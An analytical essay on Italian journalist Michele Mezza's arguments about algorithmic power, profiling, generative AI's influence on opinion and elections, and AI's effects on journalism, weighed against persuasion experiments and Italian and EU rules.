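# Michele Mezza on generative AI, ChatGPT and democracy

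## Who Michele Mezza is and what he argued before ChatGPT

Michele Mezza is an Italian journalist who writes about algorithms, the press and political power. He worked for decades at RAI, Italy's public broadcaster, and teaches at the University of Naples Federico II. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has written and spoken about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. His main argument, which predates ChatGPT, is that a few companies own the computing power that now organises much of social life, and that the people whose lives it organises should bargain with those companies over how it works.

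### Career and writings

According to the cover note of Mezza's 2018 book *Algoritmi di libertà*, which sets out this idea, he reported for RAI's radio news from the Soviet Union and China. In 1993 he worked on the plan to unify the radio news service, and in 1998 he drew up the project for RaiNews24, the broadcaster's all-news channel. Start Magazine reports that he spent forty years at RAI. Donzelli has published his books since 2011.

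His columns appear on Key4biz, an Italian news site about the digital economy. Many of them run under the heading of *Democrazia futura*, a review he helped to start. Democrazia futura (2020) lists him among its promoters in issue zero. Key4biz described him as a teacher of digital cultures in May 2021 and, by March 2023, above a column on ChatGPT and television, as a teacher of the "social epidemiology of data and algorithms". He has also written for the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, a research centre of the Italian left.

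These are columns, talks, interviews and essays, not empirical studies. Mezza argues from current events, historical parallels and many quotations, and each of his factual claims needs checking. In *Live Chat con Michele Mezza su Net-war Ucraina*, a long interview with Santaniello (2022) for a journal of digital politics, he said Elon Musk's Starlink network had 18,000 satellites, several times the number then in orbit. He also cited unnamed research forecasting that by 2032 there would be fewer relationships between people than between people and robots. Such slips do not refute an argument about power, but they mean his examples cannot prove it.

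### The reply to Umberto Eco

Mezza's *Giornalismi nella rete* ("Journalisms on the net") came out in June 2015, with a subtitle about not being subjects of Google or Facebook. Mezza told La Voce di New York that information was turning from a profession into a social practice. He saw a risk that a few "samurai of the algorithm" would direct the change and make millions of people speak and think alike.

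While receiving an honorary degree in Turin, the novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco said that social media gave the right to speak to "legions of imbeciles" who used to talk only in bars, where they did the community no harm. He also called the internet the birthplace of absurd conspiracy theories, such as the one in which Jesuits sank the Titanic. Mezza replied through the news agency ANSA that being a subject is worse than being an imbecile, and almost always leads to it. He argued that the real danger online was silent submission to companies like Facebook and Google, and that Eco would do better to defend journalists' independence from them than to speak for a caste that had lost its exclusive hold on public speech.

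The insult reflects a disagreement about what the internet is. Mezza thought Eco took it for a medium, a stand-in for television and newspapers that puts everybody on stage. Mezza compared it to the voice or the town square, a part of life with clever and stupid people in it, where contact with others adds to what each person knows. This largely fails to answer Eco's complaint about falsehood, since someone can be free of Google and still believe the story about the Jesuits. Mezza welcomes mass access to public speech but objects to the concentrated ownership behind it, and he has held that position since. VareseNews' *Dati, algoritmi e sovranità* (2026) reports that at a talk in February 2026 he called the present the ten happiest years of humanity, because billions of people can enter the public space for the first time.

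Between the Eco quarrel and the 2018 book, Mezza added a proposed remedy to his complaint about ownership. In *Algoritmi*, a short discussion paper, he and Muzi Falconi asked who negotiates the algorithm, with whom, and with what values and interests. They proposed a trade in which a company could use a person's data free of charge if that person could use the company's computing power free of charge. They also founded DigiDig, an online community with a manifesto. It argued that if the big platforms are a public space, as their owners say, then the mechanisms by which they shape language and individual choices should be intelligible and "socially negotiable". Fondazione Bassetti, a Milan foundation concerned with responsible innovation, quoted that phrase when it hosted the founders.

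### The 2018 thesis

*Algoritmi di libertà* ("Algorithms of freedom") has the subtitle "The power of calculation between domination and conflict". An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that a computer carries out, for instance to decide which post goes to the top of a news feed. Somebody has to choose whether the instructions favor the newest post, the most popular one, or the one most likely to keep the reader scrolling. In its description of the book, which Fondazione Bassetti reproduces, Donzelli questions the apparent neutrality of such systems and suggests that they express a strategy of social steering under their owners' control. Mezza was blunter when he spoke to Santaniello in 2022, dismissing the clash between humans and algorithms as a "fable" because behind every automatic system is an owner who paid for it to get a result and power.

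Mezza does not quite believe that different owners with different aims would be enough to solve the problem. In *La potenza di calcolo come scontro fra calcolanti e calcolati*, an essay for the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, Mezza (2023) argues that calculation is authoritarian by nature, whoever owns it. Drawing on the theorist Galloway and the mathematician Paolo Zellini, he reasons that an algorithm turns meaning directly into behaviour, because code, unlike a law or a sermon, does not need someone to hear and obey it. The essay came out after ChatGPT, but he probably held this view from the start, since one heading in the 2018 book is "An unconsciously executable action". The view explains why he does not ask the state to take over the platforms, although he is on the left. He writes that even a democratic state that held the computing power would leave an asymmetry between itself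 and everyone else.

The book's second claim concerns what people stand to lose. The usual worry about data is profiling, which means combining data about a person to infer traits and predict or steer behaviour. A shop knows what someone bought, a phone company knows where that person sleeps, and a social network knows which posts hold their attention. Each record is fairly dull by itself, but anyone who combines them can guess that the person is pregnant, short of money or undecided about an election, and choose a message to match. Mezza objects above all to the combining. He told Santaniello that no consent form people sign allows companies to merge their data into psychological portraits. That is too sweeping, because European data protection law permits profiling where a company has a valid legal basis for it.

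But Mezza worries more about what algorithms do to people's thinking than about profiling used to sell them things. According to Donzelli's summary of the book, the "black hole" swallowing freedom is less the use of our data to condition our lives than the way our thought conforms to the forms in which algorithms handle meaning. *Algoritmi*, the earlier discussion paper, partly explains how this happens. Computing standardises problems and indexes solutions, and each database or dictionary that people accept for the sake of speed makes them follow a logic they cannot see. Mezza had already argued in his reply to Eco that the platforms were making common sense (*senso comune*) uniform, meaning the shared assumptions and vocabulary of a community.

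Mezza argued that profiling makes people alike, even though it treats each person differently. In 2022 he said that twentieth-century advertising pushed individuals into mass identities in order to influence them, whereas platforms now isolate each individual from the community in order to profile them better. He explained the resulting sameness by saying that companies guide each personality towards whatever average is most economically advantageous. This explanation is at least consistent. One could test it by checking whether the vocabulary or opinions of heavy users converge over time, but he offers no such measurement.

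In the passage that Donzelli printed on the cover, Mezza turns to democracy and asks whether a power as pervasive as digital profiling can remain available only to "whoever pays the most", without the people being profiled even knowing about it. He argues that every law results from a conflict of interests and a social negotiation, and that the society of algorithms has no experience of such negotiation.

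His best-known pair of terms, the calculating and the calculated (*calcolanti e calcolati*), appears here. The calculating control computation, which measures and predicts the behaviour of the calculated. Donzelli credits the political formula to the preface by Giulio Giorello, a philosopher of science, who says an individual's power lies in passing from "calculated" to "calculating". Mezza also uses the pair in a section heading and has kept it ever since. The book treats communities of users, including cities, territories, universities, professions and consumer groups, as parties that can negotiate over computing power, so becoming "calculating" is not mainly a matter of everybody learning to program.

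Mezza models this bargaining (*negoziazione*) on the factory. He told Santaniello that the assembly line was a terrible and inhuman technology until the workers' movement civilised it through conflict. But strikers could stop the line, and it is not obvious what a city or a university could stop. He seems to have recognised this problem. By 2023 he was writing that workers, consumers and users were ineffective categories for this bargaining, and that nobody negotiates with an opponent who cannot hurt them. His list of negotiators no longer included consumer groups, only cities, universities and the professions.

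The unions gave him some early encouragement. In *Gli algoritmi governano la nostra vita* (2018), a VareseNews preview of a debate with Mezza and Giorello, the journalist Michele Mancino reported that the union leader Susanna Camusso had put bargaining over algorithms at the centre of union action. Five years later, Mezza complained that the congress of the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, had ignored the spread of AI to individuals.

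Mezza is not hostile to technology. Donzelli advertised the book as free of nostalgia and credited its author with a "provocative" adherence to the civilisation of the network. In his history, digital technology began well and was later captured by companies. The story starts on Californian campuses in the 1960s, with Mario Savio's free speech movement, and continues to Richard Stallman's free software. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that the left lost in the mid-1970s, when companies turned software into private property while marchers were shouting about the centrality of the working class. He is equally critical of treating technology as apocalyptic. A century ago, he argues, the left had no answer when Heidegger and his followers gave technology that meaning, which the fascist movements then used.

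### From the pandemic to war

*Il contagio dell'algoritmo* ("The contagion of the algorithm", 2020) applies the thesis to Covid-19. Mezza argued that only the technology platforms had the data needed to predict the epidemic's course, which made their computing centres "hyperstates" able to make forecasts and induce behaviour. At the book's launch, which Fondazione Bassetti summarised, he said that one response was legal action, such as the Italian competition authority's inquiry into Google. He thought it more effective for communities to insist on transparency and on permanent negotiation over computing systems. He cited as precedents London's demand that Uber share its data and a similar dispute between Copenhagen and Airbnb, and said that both cities had won.

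In the evening's discussion, Federica Lucivero, an ethics researcher at Oxford, agreed that the state had played a secondary part in handling pandemic data, but attributed this to the state's own choices. Governments had made contact-tracing apps voluntary and kept location data out of them. She argued that by presenting this as respect for freedom, they had handed their responsibilities to citizens. If she is right, governments gave away part of the power that Mezza describes as confiscated.

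Mezza turned to armed conflict in *Net-war* (2022), about the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian civilians had helped turn a traditional army into a target by sharing information about enemy positions, and he took this as evidence of how widely connection distributes decisions. He saw the role of Musk's satellites in the war as a case of a private owner intervening in geopolitics. *Connessi a morte* (2024), or "Connected to death", starts from the explosion of thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah on 17 September 2024. According to the publisher's description, Mezza argues that any device connected to the network can now be a target and that war and peace have become hard to tell apart.

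*Guerre in codice* ("Wars in code") was out by 11 January 2026, when Giovannelli (2026) reviewed it in *La guerra che non vediamo*. The book extends the idea of war to elections and the state. In it, Mezza also changes how he uses "calculating" and "calculated", without saying so. In 2018, "calculating" was a position that ordinary people still had to win. Now everyone is hunter and prey, "calculating and calculated", at the same time. That may describe life online rather well, but it suits a theory of bargaining less, because bargaining needs two distinguishable sides.

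### What a language model is

Mezza had noticed the technology behind ChatGPT before most of the public had heard of it. In the 2022 interview he named GPT-2 and GPT-3, two earlier OpenAI systems, as an emblem of how AI could take over the work of communication. Both are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. During training, the program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts its billions of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. To write, it picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and starts again. ChatGPT had further training, in which people wrote sample answers and ranked the program's own, so that it would respond to requests instead of merely continuing a text.

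The owner of a language model chooses which texts it is trained on, which answers raters should prefer and which requests it should refuse. This fits Mezza's argument about ownership. His fear of uniform thinking also applies, since a handful of models now answer questions from a very large public. His concern about profiling applies less directly, because a model can write a fluent answer without knowing anything about the person who asked. It becomes a profiling tool only if the company, or someone else with access, keeps the conversations and draws inferences from them, or gives the model data about the person it is addressing.

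## How Mezza thinks AI firms gain power over opinion, elections and the state

In April 2023 Mezza argued that ChatGPT was already a profiling tool. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had just acted against OpenAI over its handling of personal data. In *La solitudine del Garante* ("The solitude of the Garante"), Mezza asked whether anyone who holds a large amount of public data can reuse it to change people's opinions. He thinks they can, and most of what he has since said about elections and the state depends on that view.

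### From data to opinion

Before ChatGPT, Mezza already objected to profiling, in which companies combine the records people leave behind. He argues that generative systems now turn each profile into language whose tone and vocabulary feel familiar because they suit that user's traits. The systems' owners can use this language to spread ideas and habits, shifting people's view of things in the direction the owners want. Mezza compares this to playing poker with a man who can read your cards.

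Mezza cites Joseph Stiglitz on the combining of data. Stiglitz, who shared a Nobel prize for work on markets in which one side knows more than the other, warned that private control of so much data lets a few parties know everything about those they deal with. Mezza calls him an undoubted devotee of the free market, which is odd because Stiglitz is one of its best-known critics. The economic point is sound, since a seller who knows how badly you need a flight can charge you more for it. But that seller profits from a need you already have, and Mezza's poker player likewise takes your money without changing your mind. Mezza needs separate evidence that knowing about people is enough to change what they want or how they vote.

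Mezza then reverses a saying of Sherlock Holmes, who says in *The Sign of the Four* that one man is an insoluble puzzle but men in the aggregate are a mathematical certainty. Mezza thinks this idea guided the twentieth-century consumer economy, in which advertisers could predict what a million shoppers would do but not what any one of them would. He dates the turning point to 1957, when Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, Roland Barthes's *Mythologies* and Edgar Morin's book on film stars appeared. In the 1990s the mass society built on factory work broke up, and in Mezza's view companies now redirect the mass by influencing people one at a time.

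This overstates the change. A company predicts one person's behavior from the past behavior of thousands of people with similar records, so the prediction is still about a group, though a smaller one, and it often fails for the individual. Mezza partly concedes this when he calls the results "categorial profiles".

### The all-time football team

The essay opens with a game in which sports journalists asked ChatGPT to name the strongest football team ever. The team it chose had two ball-playing centre-backs, Franco Baresi and Franz Beckenbauer, with no marker beside them and, by Mezza's count, five centre-forwards. Mezza thinks this team would struggle in Italy's second division, and he compares it to the Harlem Globetrotters, the exhibition basketball team.

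Mezza gives two explanations. One, which is plausible, is that ChatGPT answers from whatever prevails in its training data, so a question about the strongest team produced a list of the eleven strongest players. He also says that the system had profiled the people asking, based on its earlier exchanges with each of them, and had adjusted the line-up to please them.

Mezza described this kind of tailoring as fact, but ChatGPT could not yet do it in April 2023. It could use earlier messages within a conversation, but it began each new conversation without them. OpenAI started testing memory across chats in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations more generally. In 2023 the company did store conversations and could train later models on them, so a data protection authority had good reason to take an interest.

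Other people who asked for a team got much the same one. The line-up he describes matches the one in GiveMeSport's *What would popular AI tool ChatGPT say is football’s greatest XI*, which the account Score 90 requested. La Voz printed a team that ChatGPT gave to the Qatari broadcaster beIN Sports, and Sportface's *La miglior formazione di sempre secondo l’intelligenza artificiale* has another. Eight players appear in all three: Cafu, Maldini, Beckenbauer, Zidane, Maradona, Messi, Ronaldo and Pelé. A fourth request, in FourFourTwo's *We asked ChatGPT for the greatest XI of all time*, also produced Baresi and Beckenbauer at centre-back. Shared training data is a much simpler explanation than similar profiles, though football journalists may well have those.

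Mezza makes a better point about the audience. He suspects that many fans would love this team, and that in Latin America or Asia its admirers might far outnumber the experts who laugh at it. With an audience that large, any thesis finds enough supporters to look plausible, and the AI system can then use their approval as its reference. He asks whether ChatGPT is answering users' questions or setting the question itself and drawing users towards its own solutions. It could do this without profiling them, and the near-identical line-ups are mild evidence that it does.

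### Cambridge Analytica and the persuasion experiments

Mezza illustrates the reversed saying with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He calls it the mechanism that polluted that election. Investigators established that the company had misused data, but not that it had changed the result, and neither the US Federal Trade Commission nor Britain's Information Commissioner's Office measured how many votes moved. The Federal Trade Commission found that the company had deceived Facebook users about what it collected. The Information Commissioner's Office reported in October 2020 that the company had relied largely on commonly available techniques. It also thought that the company's predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to build its models.

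Past evidence on political advertising generally suggests a small effect. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) give a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point of vote choice, which can still matter in a close race. But Mezza's claim is about conversational systems, which researchers have now tested directly.

The best evidence for Mezza's view comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of a participant moving closer to the opponent's view were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates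 between two people without it. This figure compares odds and is not the share of people who changed their minds. When GPT-4 did not have the information, the odds were 21.9 per cent higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. Human debaters were not detectably more persuasive when they had the same information.

That is close to what Mezza describes, but the estimate is imprecise. Only 150 of the debates were between a participant and GPT-4 with personal data, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161 per cent. The effect was not statistically significant on topics where people already had strong opinions.

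A far larger study found that personal data added little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them, for nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They gave the model the person's starting opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations labelled with such details, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

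Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation without personal data moved opinion by about 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but with different further training from OpenAI, were 3.5 points apart.

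Smaller studies are divided. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 wrote for a particular reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage either. But *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported that matching political advertisements to personality made them more persuasive. In Mezza's favour, someone who talks politics with a chatbot for nine minutes reveals a good deal, so even a model that starts with no information about them can adapt to them.

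Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied real elections. As Vargiu and Nai describe it, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that gain remained a month later. The chatbot tailored its arguments to each participant's stated preferences, so the overall gain does not show how much the tailoring contributed.

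Chatbots can therefore move political opinion in a short conversation, but most of their persuasive power does not come from profiles. This weakens the middle of Mezza's argument but leaves his concern about ownership largely unaffected. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful actors with privileged access to the best training methods could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

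However, owners are not the only ones who can do this. Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose its replies. In these experiments, the researchers chose which views the models argued for. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 12,988 participants in which chatbots from the leading companies accepted the assigned political task in every conversation. A campaign could give such instructions as easily as a researcher, which fits Mezza's 2018 worry about "whoever pays the most" better than his 2023 claim that opinion goes where the owners want.

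Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside an experiment would choose to sustain a long, dense political discussion with a machine. Suspicion may also weaken the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this on 2,144 Americans and found that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they had read a warning that its training data favoured the other party. Some of the warnings included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Mezza has always wanted people to know who is behind the algorithm, and in this study knowing, or believing they knew, gave people some protection against persuasion.

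### What the 2022 campaign column asked for

Mezza wrote about the electoral side of this before ChatGPT existed. On 25 July 2022, during an Italian general election campaign, Key4biz published his column on bots, Russian hackers and political profiling, under a headline about whether Agcom, the communications regulator, would open its eyes. A column in Terzogiornale during the same campaign sets out detailed demands. Mezza probably wrote it, but his byline is unconfirmed. The columnist writes as a journalist on the same subjects and quotes the security executive Pierguido Iezzi, who later wrote the afterword to *Guerre in codice*.

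The columnist's best argument is that targeted messages avoid public scrutiny. A newspaper or television channel makes its claims in public, where anyone can dispute them, but a journalist cannot correct a message that only one voter has seen on their phone. This argument holds even if the messages persuade nobody, because their claims are still kept out of public debate.

Mezza wanted Agcom to obtain and publish how much each party spent online and on what, including purchases of local data and fees to profiling firms. He also wanted a law that would make bots identifiable and ban them from election propaganda.

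The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, partly meets the spending demand. Political advertisements must carry a label and a notice with the sponsor's name, the sums paid and any targeting. Online targeting requires the person's explicit consent, and advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. But the disclosures cover individual advertisements, while the columnist wanted each party's whole online spending plan. The regulation does not ban bots either. *Profilazione e micro-targeting a scopo politico-elettorale*, an Italian law article that assesses the regulation, expresses the same concern as the columnist for the integrity of public discourse as well as the right to vote.

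Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. That removes much of the paid targeting from the biggest platforms, but it also gives parties a reason to use ordinary posts, influencers and automated accounts, where advertising rules help least. Italian law also has gaps. According to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, digital platforms still face no explicit limits during the pre-election silence, and Agcom's president has asked parliament to extend the silence to them.

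### War elections and the privatised state

In *Guerre in codice* Mezza predicts "war elections", in which propaganda becomes military logistics. Giovannelli quotes his claim that a few people equipped with data and algorithms can "easily" deform a country's electoral will. The experiments do not support "easily", because they found a shift of only a few points after a conversation that volunteers were paid to hold, which is far from controlling an election. But Mezza also writes that the most advanced hybrid war attacks a community's words and interpretive frames, and surveys about candidates would mostly not detect that.

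The book calls profiling "programmed violence". In his February 2026 talk, as VareseNews reported it, Mezza called it "preventive violence" because it labels people and anticipates what they will do. Calling it violence is an exaggeration when the profile is used to target advertisements, but much less of one when the state acts on it. The Next Web's *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp* describes ImmigrationOS, which the American data company Palantir built for US immigration enforcement under a $30 million contract. The system merges records into a single profile that identifies the next person for an officer to find, and critics say it does so whether or not the records are accurate.

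Palantir is also the best evidence for Mezza's claim that sovereignty is moving from states to computing centres. Start Magazine reports that a May 2025 contract gave the company the job of managing data from US public agencies, and that Maven, its military system, has become central infrastructure for the Pentagon. Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 after employees protested, and Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir took on the work.

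But a government that can replace one supplier with another has not lost its sovereignty. In the American cases, the state chose the purpose and paid for the work, so the company strengthened the state. The loss of sovereignty is clearer when a country depends on a foreign supplier it cannot easily replace. According to The Stack, several European countries have moved to drop Palantir from public contracts over this concern, which suggests they can still replace it.

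Automation raises a separate problem of responsibility. In the February talk, Mezza distinguished a drone that sends an image for somebody to judge from a system that selects the target itself. In the book, he expects people to excuse themselves afterwards by saying "I obeyed the algorithm." By his own reasoning about owners, the excuse is false, because somebody bought the system, accepted its error rate and allowed it to act. He warns that so many people contribute to the decision that each can blame the software.

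### "We sell ontology"

Mezza's favourite example of private power over the state is the sentence "we sell ontology". In the same talk, he said that someone who writes this to shareholders is selling categories, vocabularies and visions of the world. He also repeatedly brought up Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir. If he meant that Thiel wrote the sentence, he was wrong, because Palantir's shareholder letters come from its chief executive, Alex Karp. The company's head of communications told Fortune (2025) that she reads them before publication but never edits them.

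Ontology, the philosophical study of what exists, is also the name of a Palantir product. Sherwood News' *What the heck is Palantir’s “Ontology”?* explains that the software links an organisation's scattered data into a model of the things the organisation deals with. A manufacturer's model might contain suppliers, shipments, warehouses and products, so that when a shipment is late, the system updates everything that depends on it. Building the model can take months of work with Palantir's engineers, which makes Palantir very hard to replace.

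The phrase is less sinister than Mezza makes it sound, though he is not entirely wrong. Somebody has to decide which things the model contains and how they relate. Those decisions are bookkeeping in a warehouse, but in a police or welfare database they may determine who counts as a member of a household or an associate of a suspect. Officials who work with those categories every day may stop noticing that somebody chose them.

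This is also the best reply Mezza could make to the persuasion experiments. Researchers had a chatbot argue for a position, then asked participants to rate that position. They did not measure the effect of millions of people using the same few systems for years to summarise the news, draft letters and look things up. That influence would come from the systems' defaults, such as which facts they put first in a summary, which word they use for a group of migrants, or which options they offer when someone asks what to do. It would not require users to change their minds about anything. Mezza told his audience that if you speak the way Silicon Valley thinks, "the match isn't even played".

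The reply is plausible, but Mezza has not shown that it is true, and a short survey cannot settle it. A better test would be to give comparable groups different assistants for several months, then compare the words they choose and the problems they think worth raising. If the reply is true, Mezza would also have to give up part of his theory. A default shapes common sense most effectively when everyone receives the same one, so this kind of power doesn't require profiles or a reversal of Sherlock Holmes. The 2022 demands would also do little about it, since a party's payments to profiling firms don't show what words a chatbot uses with everybody.

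## What generative AI does to journalism and other knowledge work

In *La solitudine del Garante*, Mezza divides any job that calls for discretion into a chain of tasks: gathering information, processing it, comparing and combining the results, and publishing them. A court reporter, for example, collects the judgment and the lawyers' comments, works out what the judge decided, compares that with earlier rulings and writes the story. An algorithm can take over any of these tasks. The reporter may hand them over one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and so give up the whole job without ever deciding to.

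Mezza is less concerned here with lost jobs than with what people give away when they pass tasks to an algorithm. Each task leaves data behind, and he thinks those data give access to the knowledge itself before the work is finished. If an experienced reporter asks a chatbot to summarise a court judgment, rejects its opening and tells it to lead with the damages, the company that runs the chatbot has a record of how that reporter edits. Whether the company can learn from the record depends on the contract. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default, so the risk is greater when journalists use personal accounts.

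Mezza uses an odd football team picked by ChatGPT to explain what he thinks remains human. A coach has know-how from experience and results, including a sense of which players complement one another, whereas ChatGPT mechanically listed champions. The newsroom equivalent might be knowing that a ministry tends to publish its bad figures on Friday evenings.

But his account of the chain undermines this distinction. If each task leaves data that a system can learn from, some of the know-how will pass into the system too. He also admits that the wording of the question was partly at fault, and he advises leading ChatGPT through progressively narrower questions, so someone who understood football might have got a decent team out of it. Mezza could have drawn a safer boundary around work that leaves no text to learn from, such as persuading a frightened witness to talk, and around answering for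 mistakes.

He had already applied the idea to other professions in his 2022 interview with Santaniello. In schools, he said, automation begins with ancillary services, moves on to support and finally reaches teaching. In law, it covers preparing cases and "in many cases" the final judgment, justified by the demand for speed. The claim about judgments needs an example, but he names no court that lets software decide. He doesn't object to automating a profession as such, since he saw automated diagnosis and treatment as the only way to give seven billion people adequate medical care.

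### From distributor to certifier

In the same interview, Mezza explained why newspapers had lost their income. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, treated communication as moving a message from one point to another. Mezza said journalists had always believed that people paid them to give meaning to events, when the value lay in moving the content. Once somebody found more efficient ways to do that, people stopped paying. News had gone from scarce, expensive and private to abundant, free and public.

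Shannon's work is weak support for this. He set meaning aside because engineers did not need it to design a telephone line, and he was not describing what newspaper readers pay for. But the economic point does not depend on him. Bartoli, Rossano and colleagues, in a report for the Order of Journalists, which keeps Italy's professional register, also trace the old newspaper model to scarce physical space and strong advertising revenue.

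Mezza concluded that the journalist's work had moved from finding news to picking it out of the noise and interpreting it. He thought journalists had to master the computer code behind their sources rather than rely on consultants. He said that only people who hold the keys to "this new digital intelligence" can certify that something is authentic. His examples of the new journalism were BuzzFeed and Vice, which he knew from a book by Jill Abramson, a former editor of the New York Times. Both were fluent in digital culture but still struggled to make money, and in 2023 BuzzFeed closed its news division and Vice filed for bankruptcy.

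He called this upheaval in American newsrooms a "mediamorphosis" and used the word again in the title of a Key4biz column of 22 March 2023, *Chat GPT e la mediamorfosi della televisione*.

By February 2026, Mezza had come to see certification as the journalist's main job. At the talk that VareseNews reported, he said that journalists no longer distribute information, because the news now chases us, and that they should instead certify the languages of "digital prostheses". In 2022 he had used "intelligent prostheses" for systems that take over human discretion, so he presumably means that journalists should vouch for the language AI systems produce.

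Mezza is right that newspapers have lost control of distribution. Bartoli and colleagues report that traffic to news sites has fallen by 67 per cent from Facebook and by half from X. But news reaches people only after somebody has found it. If no reporter attends a council meeting and nobody records it, an AI system has nothing to summarise, however carefully someone certifies its language. Mezza's certifier depends on other people continuing to gather news, which Mezza considers less central.

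Mezza gave no procedure for certification, so this example is an interpretation. Suppose a local paper wants to use a language model to summarise council meetings. An editor could first test several models on old meetings that the paper's reporters attended, then record which version the paper chose and who owns it. The paper could restrict the model to the minutes and recordings, and require each statement to link to the passage that supports it. It could also keep the prompts, since a prompt such as "summarise the row over the new mosque" presupposes that there was a row.

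A reporter would then check each summary against the recording, and the newspaper would tell readers what the model did and who checked it. Most of this is ordinary editing, but Mezza's word "languages" suggests that the reporter should check the vocabulary as well as the facts. A summary can be accurate and still call the same people "migrants" in one paragraph and "illegals" in the next, or describe a tax only as a burden. The reporter could catch this by having two models from different companies summarize the same meeting and comparing their wording, though that would miss any habit the two models share.

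### What unions, publishers and the Order have done

In the April 2023 essay, Mezza complained that the organisations that should take up these questions had ignored them. The CGIL's congress had not discussed work in this context, and the congress of FNSI, the national federation of journalists' unions, had not discussed what journalists do in the face of such risks. The Democratic Party, Italy's main centre-left party, had left digital citizenship out of its new principles. Mezza wanted each organisation to make someone at the highest level explicitly responsible for the contest with the platforms.

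This was a little harsh, since ChatGPT was less than four months old when the CGIL met. But journalists had had some warning. In November 2020 Mezza presented research on newsroom automation that the University of Naples had carried out under the Order's patronage. VareseNews' *Intelligenza artificiale "roba da giornalisti", ma in Italia non è così* (2020), which reports on that event, opens with a call for newspapers to set up structures that can govern technological change.

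The press bodies discussed AI at a journalism festival in November 2023, which Michele Mancino covered in VareseNews' *L'intelligenza artificiale è addestrata dall'uomo. È questo il vero pericolo* (2023). FNSI's general secretary, Alessandra Costante, said that journalism must not repeat the mistake it made with the internet, when it left the management to web companies. Stefano De Alessandri, chief executive of the ANSA news agency, spoke for the publishers' federation, FIEG, and promised general guidelines and a code for each company. He expected AI to raise productivity by relieving newsrooms of low-value work. Carlo Bartoli, the Order's president, worried about verification and the loss of know-how, a concern close to Mezza's.

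The Order has since adopted a new code of ethics, in force from June 2025. Under Article 19, AI cannot replace journalists, who must tell the public when and how they have used it and remain responsible for checking the result. In The Fix's *How Italy's journalists' association is regulating AIs* (2025), the journalist Alberto Puliafito asked two of the Order's officials what the rule covers and got different answers. Gianluca Amadori thought journalists should cite the tools they use for research, summaries and translation in every piece. Bartoli described a duty to inform readers when a journalist produces text, images or audio with generative AI.

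Article 19 also binds only journalists. Amadori told Puliafito that the Order can only send publishers invitations and recommendations, although editors-in-chief are subject to its rules. Yet publishers and newsroom managers usually choose the AI systems, so a reporter could face discipline for failing to disclose a tool that management had built into the newsroom's software. According to FNSI, the Order made concrete proposals to the publishers and got no reply.

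A collective contract could bind publishers, but journalists have not obtained one. They went on strike on 28 November 2025, 27 March 2026 and 16 April 2026, according to *Solidarietà allo sciopero dei giornalisti* (2026) by USB, a sympathetic union. Alto Adige's *Giornalisti in sciopero* (2025) reports that for the first strike, FNSI asked for a contract that would regulate AI and secure fair pay for content that publishers pass to the web. By the third, FNSI was complaining that the contract had expired ten years earlier and that no rules governed the use of AI. L'Unione Sarda's *Today marks the third strike by Italian journalists* prints that statement with FIEG's reply, which objects to 40 days of annual leave and extra pay for Sunday work. The reply refers to "epochal technological innovation" but never mentions AI.

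The contract had still not been renewed on 18 November 2026, when the union's national council voted unanimously that publishers should receive public subsidies only if they renew it (FNSI, 2026). Mezza's complaint therefore no longer fits FNSI, which has made AI one of its demands and gone on strike over a contract that would cover it. His broader point about bargaining looks stronger, because three strikes have not produced a rule on AI.

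The Order is in dispute with We News, a site where, in Mezza's terms, software has taken over every link in the chain. We News, which is owned by a Hong Kong company, presents 120 "editorial AI agents", including a correspondent for each province. Punto Informatico's *L'OdG contro We News, ma è solo la punta dell'iceberg* reports that in July 2026 the Order complained to Agcom and the justice ministry, and raised the possibility of seizing the site. The Order objected that We News had no registration and no qualified editor, and that readers might take the agents for real journalists. Punto Informatico replies that We News at least admits to using AI, while thousands of other sites publish generated articles under pseudonyms. Neither Article 19 nor a union contract would apply to a site that employs no journalists.

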